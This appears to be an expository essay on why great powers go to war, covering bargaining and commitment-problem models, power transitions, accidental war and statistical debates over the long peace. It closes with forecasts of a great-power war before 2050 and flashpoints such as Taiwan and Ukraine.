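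A state can announce that it will fight, but it would have reason to say the same if it were bluffing. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be convincing, a state has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army. Such steps are convincing largely because they risk war.

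Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, accepts that secrets can lead to war but thinks they explain some wars badly. In long civil wars, each side usually learns within a few years what the other can do, yet the fighting continues. Other wars begin after the uncertainty has ended. In 1938 a senior British official could still believe that Hitler might stop at Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. By August 1939 the government had learned that he would not, which made Britain more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

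A prize that nobody can divide might also prevent a deal. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon doubted that many disputes are really indivisible, since states can add money or other issues to the bargain. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Powell argues that states could strike a deal even over an indivisible prize. If one state has a 60% chance of winning the prize by force, the two could hold a lottery that gives it the same chance and avoid the losses of war, though the loser of the lottery could still choose to fight.

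### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This can cause a war even between governments that have no secrets from each other. For great powers, the most important commitment problem comes from a shift in power.

Fearon modelled this as states bargaining in every period over how to divide a benefit worth 1. Whoever wins a war takes the whole benefit from then on. Suppose a declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, and war would reduce its payoff by the equivalent of 0.1 in every period. War now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The state gives the present period 10% of the weight in its calculations and the future 90%.

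Now suppose its chance of winning will fall to 30% in the next period and stay there. War will then be worth only 0.2 to it, so the rising state will be able to offer 0.2 and no more. The most the rising state can do to prevent a war is to give up everything today. For the declining state, that is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

This is less than 0.5, so it fights. If its chance of winning fell only to 55%, the later deal would be worth 0.45, and the calculation would be

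0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505

This is slightly better than war, so a deal exists. The turning point is a fall of between five and six percentage points.

Even with a fall to 30%, some divisions would suit both sides. If the rising state would also lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.3 to it now, and both states would be better off with a permanent split of 55 to 45 in the declining state's favour. But once power had shifted, the rising state could demand 80%, and its rival would rather give in than fight. Greater restraint by the rising state might not prevent war either. In Powell's version of the argument, the declining state keeps everything except what the rising state could secure by force. That would leave it 0.4 in later periods instead of 0.2, but waiting would be worth 0.46, still less than the 0.5 it could expect from fighting now.

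The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. If the same decline from 60% to 30% happened over six periods, in steps of five points, the rising state could offer enough to prevent war at every step, although it would have to hand over almost everything at first. Powell finds in several models of war and political conflict that bargaining breaks down if power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. A breakthrough in AI might shift power that fast.

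Making war more damaging deters it less than one might expect, because a state that is afraid to fight now will also be afraid to fight later, when its rival can exploit that fear. In the example with the fall to 30%, the declining state would still attack unless the damage it suffered from war equaled at least half the value of everything at stake. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, so in this model a leader would start a preventive war between nuclear powers only if they believed the fighting could stay limited.

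The political scientist Jack Levy sums up the logic of preventive war as "better now than later". Fearon adds that a declining state may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. This fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but Fearon did not think it was enough to cause the war, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

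A rising state can sometimes reassure its rival by giving away part of its new strength. European powers used to do this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* identifies another way to avoid war. If rivals can see a state arming, it knows that they may attack before it finishes, so it does not start. On this account, a preventive war also requires uncertainty about whether a state is arming, and the victim may not have been arming. The argument applies better to weapons programmes, which a government can forgo, than to economic growth, which few governments would give up to calm a rival.

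*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds that unlikely but extreme shifts in power are more dangerous than likely but moderate ones. This fits the worked example, where a deal is possible only if the fall is small. A state may have more reason to fight over a small chance of disastrous decline than over a steady, predictable one.

Territory can create the same problem when it is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

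An advantage in striking first can also lead to war. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first but only 40% if B does, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute by fighting. A will attack unless it gets at least 60%, and B will attack unless it gets at least 50%. These shares add up to more than the whole, so no division can keep the peace. Fearon doubted that the advantage is often this large. In 1914 European leaders believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and makes every other obstacle to peace harder to overcome.

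### The security dilemma

Many accounts of war begin with fear rather than a disputed prize, as in the security dilemma that drives arms races. In the 1620s the Hapsburg general Wallenstein planned a fleet on the Baltic. According to a historian quoted in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, Wallenstein considered it purely defensive because he feared a Swedish attack. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden saw the Hapsburg advance towards the Baltic as a threat to his own country and invaded Germany in 1630.

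The security dilemma arises because states cannot commit to using their weapons only in defence. If two states could do so, neither would have reason to fear the other's fleet. Fearon objects that this explains arms races better than wars. Two frightened states still lose by fighting, and they could still agree to limit their forces. If one of them arms without realising that this will provoke an attack, the problem is missing information, and we still need to explain why the states did not share that information through diplomacy.

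Powell describes how an arms race could lead to war even if neither side makes a mistake. Fearon's basic model leaves out the cost of deterrence, which states must pay every year. Suppose two equal states split something worth 1 per period, and each spends 0.12 per period on arms to keep the other from attacking. Peace is then worth 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38 to each. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning everything and being able to disarm afterwards. If each side's losses from the war are equivalent to 0.1 per period, fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Both would prefer a peace with fewer weapons, but if neither trusts the other to disarm, they may prefer war to an endless arms race.

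### What the model leaves out

Fearon treats each state as a single person who calculates correctly and bears all the costs of war. He acknowledged that this is a simplification, and that irrational leaders and domestic politics also matter. The economist Chris Blattman gives a broader account in his 2022 book *Why We Fight* and in *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, published by the Modern War Institute. Two of his five causes are uncertainty and commitment problems. The other three are leaders who do not bear the costs of war, intangible aims such as glory or revenge, and misperception.

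The first of those three is weaker on its own than it may seem. Suppose a war would cost A 0.1, but its ruler feels only a tenth of that. The smallest share he will accept rises from p − 0.1 to p − 0.01, which narrows the range but does not close it. The range closes only if he expects to gain from the war itself, such as by holding on to power, and values that gain more than the other side fears the cost.

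Intangible aims can also eliminate the range of deals both sides would accept, because no division of territory can supply the glory of a victory, and a compromise may seem shameful. Blattman points out that Ukrainians refused to accept serious limits on their sovereignty even when their country looked much weaker than Russia. 80,000 Hours sees intangible aims on both sides of the Taiwan dispute, with China concerned about territorial integrity and past injustices, and the United States about democratic ideals and its reputation for defending allies.

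Misperception may matter more than secrets, because leaders' overconfidence about winning seems to come more from poor reasoning than from hidden facts. In Fearon's model, a government whose opponent refuses to back down concludes that the opponent is probably stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had revised their estimate of their chances this way during a crisis, although they often revised their view of how willing the other side was to fight. Blattman thinks dictators are especially prone to overconfidence because their advisers are afraid to bring them bad news.

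Blattman thinks all five causes contributed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin did not answer to his people, wanted a glorious legacy and badly underestimated how hard the war would be. Nobody could be sure how well Ukraine would resist or how united the West would be. Ukraine was also acquiring drones and missiles, so Russia may have felt its advantage would not last. An explanation that uses all five causes is hard to disprove, but Blattman does rank them, calling Putin's twenty-year concentration of power the root cause because it made the others worse.

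He also warns against studying only the crises that ended in war. Nationalist and short-sighted leaders governed Europe in 1914, but much the same people had got through a British-French standoff in Sudan in 1898, Austria's seizure of Bosnia in 1908 and two Balkan wars in 1912 and 1913 without a general war. A trait present in all of those crises can't explain why the last one turned out differently. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that which disputes end in fighting is partly a matter of chance. If so, theory can identify dangerous situations but cannot predict which of them will lead to war.

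### Do power transitions cause wars?

Power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced in the 1950s, holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state becomes about as strong as the leading one. Organski expected the rising state to start the war, while in Fearon's model the declining state does. Both accounts imply that the years around such a transition are dangerous. 80,000 Hours considers this kind of commitment problem central to US-China relations, and Founders Pledge also judged such periods to be particularly dangerous.

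The best-known evidence comes from Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist who wrote *Destined for War*. His project at the Belfer Center lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. Allison calls this danger the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

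The list cannot support the conclusion that the United States and China have a 75% chance of war. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that the list's definitions are unclear, that it ignores other causes of war and that its cases are a biased selection. A commentary from RSIS (2019), a school of international studies in Singapore, gives an example of the unclear definitions, noting that the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs in the seventeenth century but leaves out Prussia's challenge to Austria.

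The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* replies that the project tried to include every case since 1500, and that a complete list cannot be a biased sample. This defence works only if there is a clear test for what counts as a case. But the same page acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power, and that the project relied on historians' judgement. It also reports that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria, so most wars were unrelated to a change of leadership. This limits how much of the history of war such changes could explain, though it leaves open whether they are dangerous.

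Even a perfect list of sixteen cases would be a small sample. If the cases were independent, twelve wars would be consistent with a true rate of war anywhere from about 48% to 93%. But they are not independent, since the Hapsburgs appear in three of the first four, and France allied itself with the Ottomans against them. Hanania writes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison himself grants the work might not withstand statistical scrutiny.

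The list also has no comparison group. Richard Ned Lebow reports in *The Past and Future of War* that great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% of the time in the eighteenth and 29% of the time between 1815 and 1914. A rivalry that lasted decades in the earlier period would very probably have included a war no matter which side was rising. To show that a change of leadership adds to the danger, researchers would have to compare these pairs of states with similar pairs whose relative power was stable.

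Lebow examined wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers and found no support for power-transition theory. Rising and dominant powers rarely attacked each other, preferring to attack weak states and declining former great powers. Most of the largest wars began as limited ones that escalated by mistake. He thinks states fought mainly for standing rather than security. His findings depend on contested categories too, since he also relied on the views of policymakers and historians to decide which states counted as dominant. When he and a colleague ranked states by multiplying economic output by population, Russia came out as the leading power for most of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, although contemporaries thought it was France and then Britain. By the same measure, China overtook the United States in the 1980s, which would mean that the most feared power transition of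 this century happened decades ago without a war.

The evidence is better for the narrower claim in Fearon's model, which concerns expected changes in power. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) used a statistical model to forecast states' future strength, as a stand-in for what leaders expected. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, its opponent became more likely to attack it. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, made the stronger claim that every great-power war between 1848 and 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest", but Levy has argued that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war.

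A rapid shift in power probably raises the risk of war, but nobody has measured the size of this effect well for great powers. Cases in which power shifted peacefully suggest what might reduce the risk. Spain began to overtake Portugal in the 1490s, and in 1494 the two divided the newly discovered lands by treaty. The Belfer Center attributes the peace partly to exhaustion and partly to the pope, who could threaten to excommunicate either king. Each king had reason to expect the other to keep the deal because the pope could punish a breach, but no third party has comparable authority over the United States and China.

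### Wars that start by accident

A war could also begin because one side mistakes an accident for an attack. On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew to the Arctic to collect data on Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars the pilot needed to navigate, and he strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect him. He realised his mistake and turned back before the fighters met. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation, since it had come when everything was ready for combat.

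Warning systems have also reported attacks that were not happening. On 9 November 1979 screens at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile strike, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack, and ended the alert within minutes. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

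80,000 Hours concludes from the Cold War's many close calls that the world was "somewhat lucky" to avoid a major war. One could also conclude that the safeguards worked, since people caught every error in time. The three incidents support these views to different degrees. In 1979 officers checked one source of information against others, as the system required. In 1983 the outcome depended more on one man's judgement, although his superiors might also have doubted a report of only five missiles. Luck played a larger part in the U-2 incident, because no procedure brought the pilot back before the fighters reached him. Even then, a clash between a few aircraft would have started a nuclear war only if leaders had chosen to respond with one. On the same day a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate.

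As with deterrence, a perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. Safeguards that failed one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of catching ten false alarms in a row. Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose an error has to get past three people, each of whom would normally miss it one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, it gets past all of them one time in a thousand. In a crisis, each might miss it half the time because all three expect an attack, and it would then get through one time in eight. 80,000 Hours notes that leaders were more likely to see hostile intent in accidents when tension was high. Safeguards that work well in calm years may therefore be much less reliable in a crisis.

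Accidents are linked to the bargaining that Fearon described because governments in a crisis put their forces on alert partly to prove that they are not bluffing, and every alert creates more chances for a mistake. That risk helps make the signal convincing, so leaders who want to win a confrontation have a reason to keep some of it.

Most wars have not started by accident, and 80,000 Hours expects the next great-power war, if there is one, to be a deliberate choice. It considers a technical malfunction perhaps the most likely accidental trigger, although malfunctions have become rarer as monitoring systems have improved. A collision between warships or aircraft may be harder to contain. Officers can dismiss a false alarm once other sensors show that no missiles are coming, but a collision may kill people, and each government has to decide whether the other meant it.

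## How likely is a great-power war this century?

Most researchers who estimate the chance of a great-power war start with how often such wars have happened. 80,000 Hours reports that great powers have fought about two wars a century for the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year. If that rate continued, the chance of another war before 2100 would be more than three in four. But the rate depends heavily on which wars one counts, and many researchers think the risk has fallen since 1945.

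### Which wars count

The figure of two a century comes from counts of "general wars", which are much rarer than wars between great powers. Jack Levy counted a war as general only if at least two-thirds of the great powers took part and it killed more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. He found ten in five centuries. When he compared seven studies of such wars, the average was 1.5 a century.

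Levy's full list gives a far higher rate. Goldstein reprints it in *Data Analysis 3* and counts 64 wars between 1495 and 1975 with great powers on both sides, or one every seven and a half years. The list treats the Thirty Years' War as four separate wars and includes some small ones, such as an English intervention in France in 1562 that killed about 6,000 soldiers. But most modern forecasts also include small wars, since their threshold is 1,000 battle deaths, so they cover a different kind of event from the 2% base rate.

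When the present great-power peace began depends on whether China was a great power during the Korean War. From 1950 to 1953 Chinese troops fought American, British and French forces. The Correlates of War project, which maintains the most widely used data on wars, treats China as a major power from 1950, so it
 counts Korea as a great-power war and the peace as beginning in 1953 rather than 1945. But the project's founder, J. David Singer, questioned whether China had become a major power before the war. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, accuse Singer of choosing criteria that gave the peace the length his argument needed.

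India raises a similar problem. Levy lists the Sino-Indian War of 1962 as one between China and a lesser state. Someone who thinks India was already a great power then would have to date the great-power peace from 1962.

The table's last column gives the chance, under each way of counting, that the present peace would have lasted this long if the average rate of war had never changed. The first two rows use the 80 years after 1945, and the last two use the 73 years since the Korean War.

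| Wars counted | Number | Chance per year | Chance of so long a peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wars, Levy's count | 10 in 500 years | 2% | 20% |
| General wars, average of seven studies | 1.5 a century | 1.5% | 30% |
| Wars between major powers since 1816 | 10 in 185 years | 5% | 2% |
| Wars between great powers since 1495 | 64 in 481 years | 13% | under 0.01% |

The peace could easily be luck under the narrow counts, but luck is a poor explanation under the wider ones. The table slightly overstates the case against luck because wars come in clusters, which makes long gaps more common than they would be at a constant rate. Four of the ten major-power wars since 1816, for example, began between 1853 and 1870.

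Researchers have reached very different answers by asking slightly different questions. Levy estimated that, given the previous five centuries, 44 years without a great-power war had a probability of about 0.005. Siverson and Ward put the chance of a 42-year peace at about one in three. They counted 2,660 years of peace between pairs of major powers since 1816, containing 881 overlapping periods of 42 years. One in three is too high for the long peace, because every pair stayed at peace at once, and their method counts peace between Britain and France even while Germany and Russia are fighting.

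Siverson and Ward's argument about opportunity is stronger. Between 1871 and 1913 there were on average about 20 pairs of major powers that could have fought each other, compared with about 12 between 1947 and 2000. More pairs meant more chances for war, so the earlier peace was in some ways more surprising. That period did include the Russo-Japanese War, which they treat as equivalent to the Korean War.

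However, their case has weakened as the peace has continued. They were writing about a peace of 42 years, and 73 years have now passed since the Korean War. The longest earlier gap in their list of major-power wars is 38 years, between Napoleon's defeat and the Crimean War.

### The case that war has declined

In 1986, when many people still expected the Cold War to end in nuclear war, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period since 1945 the "long peace". The psychologist Steven Pinker popularized the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the centuries.

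Great-power wars were becoming rarer long before 1945, so nuclear weapons can't explain the whole decline. Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System* lists 64 of these wars, of which 26 began in the 1500s, 17 in the 1600s, 10 in the 1700s and only 5 in the 1800s. Levy also found that over five centuries they became less frequent but more serious in every respect except duration, so a lower chance of war may not mean fewer expected deaths.

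Researchers usually explain the peace since 1945 by nuclear deterrence, democracy, trade and international institutions. Deterrence is the only one that clearly applies to every pair among the United States, Russia, China and India today. It does not rule out war, since India and Pakistan fought one in 1999 although both had nuclear weapons. According to the political scientist Greg Cashman, nuclear states still get into crises and small clashes with one another but seldom let them grow into wars.

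Rendall cites the near absence of war between democracies. This pattern now applies to many more pairs of countries, because democracies have grown from under 10% of countries in 1945 to about half today, according to 80,000 Hours. It helps explain the peace between France and Germany, but not why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought.

Trade makes war more expensive, and the value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett estimated that moving a pair of countries from the bottom tenth of economic interdependence to the top tenth cuts the risk of a deadly dispute by about a third. But *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* reworked an earlier study of such disputes to look at full-scale wars and found no clear effect of trade or alliances, though wars are so rare that it could have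 missed a real one. Even a reduction of a third would be too small to account for the long peace, and record levels of world trade did not prevent war in 1914.

International institutions probably reduce conflict less than trade or democracy does. Oneal and Russett found that countries that belong to more of the same institutions have fewer disputes, but that the benefit is smaller. The United Nations is also least able to act when great powers are involved, because five of them can each veto any action by the Security Council.

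These explanations give good reasons to expect fewer great-power wars than before 1945, mainly because of nuclear weapons, but they don't show how much the risk has fallen. Some of the causes can also reverse. Trade, for example, can shrink when governments decide they depend too much on a rival.

### What the statistical tests measured

People have mistaken a long gap between wars for lasting progress before. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes a writer who, shortly after the Crimean War began, called the nearly forty years of peace before it "unparalleled". Statisticians have tried to find out whether the peace since 1945 is better evidence of lasting progress.

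The sceptics build on the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist. Richardson argued that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes have a heavy tail, with a few wars vastly larger than the rest. Such a process can produce long quiet periods without any change in the underlying risk.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes a test of this idea, first published in 2018, that used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. A large war began every 2.7 years on average between 1914 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars but gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical record, and repeated this many times. About 62% of these simulated histories contained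 a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one.

Clauset also asked how long the post-war peace would have to last to be convincing evidence that the risk of war had fallen. If large wars kept starting at the slower post-war rate, it would take about 100 more years, counting from 2003. Having no large wars at all would have shortened this by only a few decades, and that is no longer possible after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Clauset's result is therefore compatible with a real fall in the risk of war, although he thinks it rules out a dramatic one.

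The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a gloomier conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often two states exchanged fire, relative to the number of pairs that could realistically have fought. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the two world wars. The rate fell around the end of the Cold War, but only to about the level of the late 1800s. He also found no sign that wars have become less deadly once they start.

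The Correlates of War data that Braumoeller used for this comparison include only 23 states in 1816, because before 1920 a country needed senior diplomatic missions with Britain and France to count as a state. All but two, Turkey and the United States, were European. Europe had just emerged from the Napoleonic Wars into one of the calmest periods in its history, so Braumoeller was in effect comparing a peaceful Europe with the whole modern world, which could hide a decline.

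Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found no trend in how often very large wars occur. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the average wait for a war with at least 10 million casualties at 136 years, or 52 years if past casualties are scaled up to today's population. If such wars occur at random, the chance of going 70 years without one is about 60% with an average wait of 136 years and 26% with an average wait of 52 years.

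The economist Michael Spagat accepted these calculations but not the conclusion that nothing has changed. In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), he imagines that the average rate of wars of this size fell in 1945 from one per century to one every 500 years. Detecting that change from the timing of wars alone would take about 300 years without such a war, by the usual standard that luck would produce the result less than 5% of the time. Spagat also doubts that one unchanging process could have produced both Roman battles and nuclear attacks. He thinks it reasonable to use other evidence, such as the transformation of relations within Western Europe.

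By the same standard, if the yearly risk of a great-power war had been 2% before 1945, the peace would have to last 148 years, until 2093, before luck became an implausible explanation. The lack of a detectable change so far therefore gives us little reason to believe that the risk has stayed the same.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used a change-point test to estimate whether and when the pattern of battle deaths changed across 95 wars between states. They modelled wars of every size, not only the largest, and found that the pattern most likely changed for the better in 1950. Cunen told PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, that Clauset had looked for a change only in 1945.

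The date of the change is uncertain. In an interview with Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, Hjort said it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. An earlier analysis of his had pointed to 1965. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) allowed for any number of changes and found them in the first half of the nineteenth century, around the two world wars, and near the end of the Cold War. This supports the idea that war has changed since 1945, but also suggests the present pattern might not last, since earlier ones did not.

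*Pi-Change* (2026) adds a little evidence that large conflicts have become less deadly over the past 80 years. It tests a method that lets researchers specify in advance where they expect a change. The test used 1914 and 1939 as likely dates because the theory suggested them, so the result is weaker evidence than if the method had found those dates without being given them. The data also end in 2007 and include civil and colonial wars.

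Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by the world's population. Pinker and Spagat do, because this shows how much danger a typical person faced. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that the result would almost always show a decline, even if wars were as large and frequent as before. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found that wars have not become more severe despite strong population growth. Optimists can take this as progress, though pessimists can reply that the number of deaths hasn't fallen.

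None of these tests isolates wars between great powers. Most examine how deadly wars become once they start, or how often any two states fight. There have been only about ten major-power wars since 1816, too few for this kind of analysis. Such wars could have become much less likely without visibly changing data dominated by smaller states' wars. The statistical dispute is therefore mostly about a different question and has no clear answer, so the other evidence is still useful.

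### What eighty quiet years should change

A simpler method is to compare how well two possibilities fit what has happened. Suppose the yearly chance of a great-power war is either 2%, as before 1945, or 0.5%, because nuclear weapons and other changes have cut it by three-quarters. Someone who initially finds these equally plausible should then take account of the 80 years without a war.

| | Risk is still 2% a year | Risk is 0.5% a year |
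|---|---|---|
| Belief before looking at the record | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of 80 quiet years | 20% | 67% |
| Belief afterwards | 23% | 77% |
| Chance of a war before 2050 | 37% | 11% |

The third row follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each starting belief by how well it predicted the evidence and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The quiet years are more than three times as likely if the risk is 0.5%, so that possibility becomes more than three times as likely as the other. The overall chance of a war before 2050 is

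0.23 × 37% + 0.77 × 11% ≈ 17%

Half of the 17% comes from the possibility that the risk is unchanged, even though the calculation treats this as the less likely case. The same beliefs imply about a 41% chance of a great-power war over the 73 years from 2027 to 2099.

Clare made a similar calculation in 2022. He started with a 65% probability that the annual risk of a great-power war had stayed at 2% and a 35% probability that it had fallen by four-fifths. Updating on 77 years without such a war reversed those probabilities and gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100. Starting with an 80% probability of unchanged risk raised the result to 55%, while starting with 40% lowered it to 35%. 80,000 Hours reports that the same method gives 22% for the period up to 2050.

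The result depends at least as much on the annual risk of war assumed for the safer world. If that risk is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, and the risk in the more dangerous world is still 2%, the chance of a war before 2050 falls from 17% to about 8%. Eighty years of peace isn't enough to choose between the two lower figures, because such a long peace is likely under either. The choice has to rest on evidence about deterrence, near misses and current relations between the great powers.

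### What forecasters expect

Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about 30%, counting any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of his four great powers on each side. He considers any estimate from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades, and thinks a world war or widespread use of nuclear weapons is much less likely.

This 30% forecast is higher than the 22% partly because it includes smaller wars and partly because tension has risen recently. But including smaller wars also raises the base rate. At the average rate since 1816, the chance of a war between major powers between 2023 and 2050 would be nearly 80%. A 30% forecast therefore implies that great powers have become much less likely to fight.

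Estimates for similar questions vary considerably. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety put the chance of a direct great-power conflict this century at 23.5%, about half of Clare's 45%. Founders Pledge had earlier combined three models and estimated a one in three chance of a war at least on the scale of the Second World War over 100 years.

More recent forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In September 2026, its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22%, with about 3,300 forecasters. To count, a war must kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30% of the world's economy or over half its population. The forecast was 20% in March 2023 and 25% in June 2026, so it has changed little in three and a half years.

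For wars between particular countries, the latest available figures are older:

| War | Metaculus forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, before 2035 | 10% | January 2025 |
| United States and China, before 2050 | 15% | November 2025 |
| United States and Russia, before 2050 | 13.5% | November 2025 |
| China and India, by 2035 | 15% | January 2025 |

The January figures come from Metaculus. The November figure for Russia is from Metaculus-Partners and AlyssaStevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021), and the one for China appears on a page that MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021) set up for a related question. The questions about the United States count only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. In June 2023 the forecasts were 17% for a US-China war before 2035, 20% for a US-Russia war before 2050 and 19% for a China-India war before 2035.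 All three then fell by more than the shorter time remaining would explain. The US-Russia forecast had dropped to 9% by January 2025 before rising again.

If wars between the three pairs were independent, the two forecasts for 2050 and the one for China and India would together imply a 37% chance of at least one war. But the United States could fight China and Russia in the same war, which would lower the total. Including other pairs, and the risk of war between China and India after 2035, would raise it. Clare's 30% fits these figures reasonably well.

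The 22% forecast for World War Three is probably too high. It fits badly with the 37% chance of a great-power war, because both can be right only if more than half of all great-power wars would kill over 10 million people. Only two of the ten major-power wars since 1816 killed that many. At that rate, the 37% would imply only about a 7% chance of a world war. Nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely than in the past, but they also give leaders a strong reason to stop early. Different people answered each question, and forecasters may overrate the chance of a catastrophe when a question asks about it by name.

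The Metaculus forecast for *Will a world war begin before 2151?* was 60% in January 2025, up from 52% in 2023. The question defines a world war as one that involves most countries and kills more than 0.5% of humanity, or one that involves fewer countries and kills more than 1%. No forecaster has a track record over 125 years, so the forecast is closer to an opinion poll than to a tested prediction.

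Another Metaculus question shows how definitions can cause problems. Barnett (2020), in *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, asked when any two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets would be at war. In 2023 the median answer was 2048. Metaculus resolved the question as 21 April 2024, although no war began that day. The most likely reason is that Ukraine's war spending had lifted it into the top ten alongside Russia. A replacement question, which defines great powers by economy, population or permanent membership of the UN Security Council, has a median of April 2045. This implies a better than even chance of war before 2050, but only 19 people have answered.

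Experts on international relations have published surprisingly few numerical forecasts. 80,000 Hours describes one survey of 50 experts, by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century. Their median forecasts for the next 20 years were a 20% chance of a conflict between NATO and Russia, 10% for the United States and China, and 12.5% for China and India. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one conflict would also be 37%. Clare puts little weight on the survey because its report did not name the experts, describe their track records or define exactly what would count as a conflict.

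On this evidence, it is reasonable to put the chance of some war between great powers by 2050 at between one in five and one in three, and the chance of a war on the scale of the world wars at well below one in ten. Giving more weight to the long peace puts the first estimate closer to one in five, while giving more weight to present rivalries puts it closer to one in three.

### The likeliest flashpoints in late 2026

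Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no treaty obligation to defend it, and has mostly been deliberately vague about whether it would fight. This vagueness is meant to discourage both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence, but it also leaves each government guessing what the other would do. In November 2025, China warned Donald Trump over another arms sale to the island.

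Forecasters consider a war between the United States and China less likely than China attacking or blockading Taiwan. In May 2026, Improve the News' *Metaculus*, a page that collects the site's forecasts, listed a 10% chance that China would attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026. In November 2025, the forecast for active warfare between the United States and China before 2027 was 2.5%. These figures suggest that forecasters see about a one-in-four chance that a Chinese attack or blockade would lead to fighting with the United States. A blockade could be especially hard to handle, because American leaders might have to choose between firing first and letting it succeed.

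A war could also start in the South China Sea. Chinese ships regularly confront vessels from the Philippines, which, unlike Taiwan, has a defence treaty with the United States. A deadly collision would test that commitment, but the disputed reefs and fishing grounds matter much less to either great power than Taiwan does.

The main danger between NATO and Russia is that the war in Ukraine spreads. The invasion brought relations between Russia and the United States to their lowest point since the Cold War, and Russian officials have repeatedly refused to rule out using nuclear weapons. In September 2025 NATO aircraft shot down Russian drones over Poland, which shows how the fighting could reach a NATO member without anyone deciding to attack one. Forecasts collected by Improve the News in May 2026 put the chance of a ceasefire before 2027 at only 22%.

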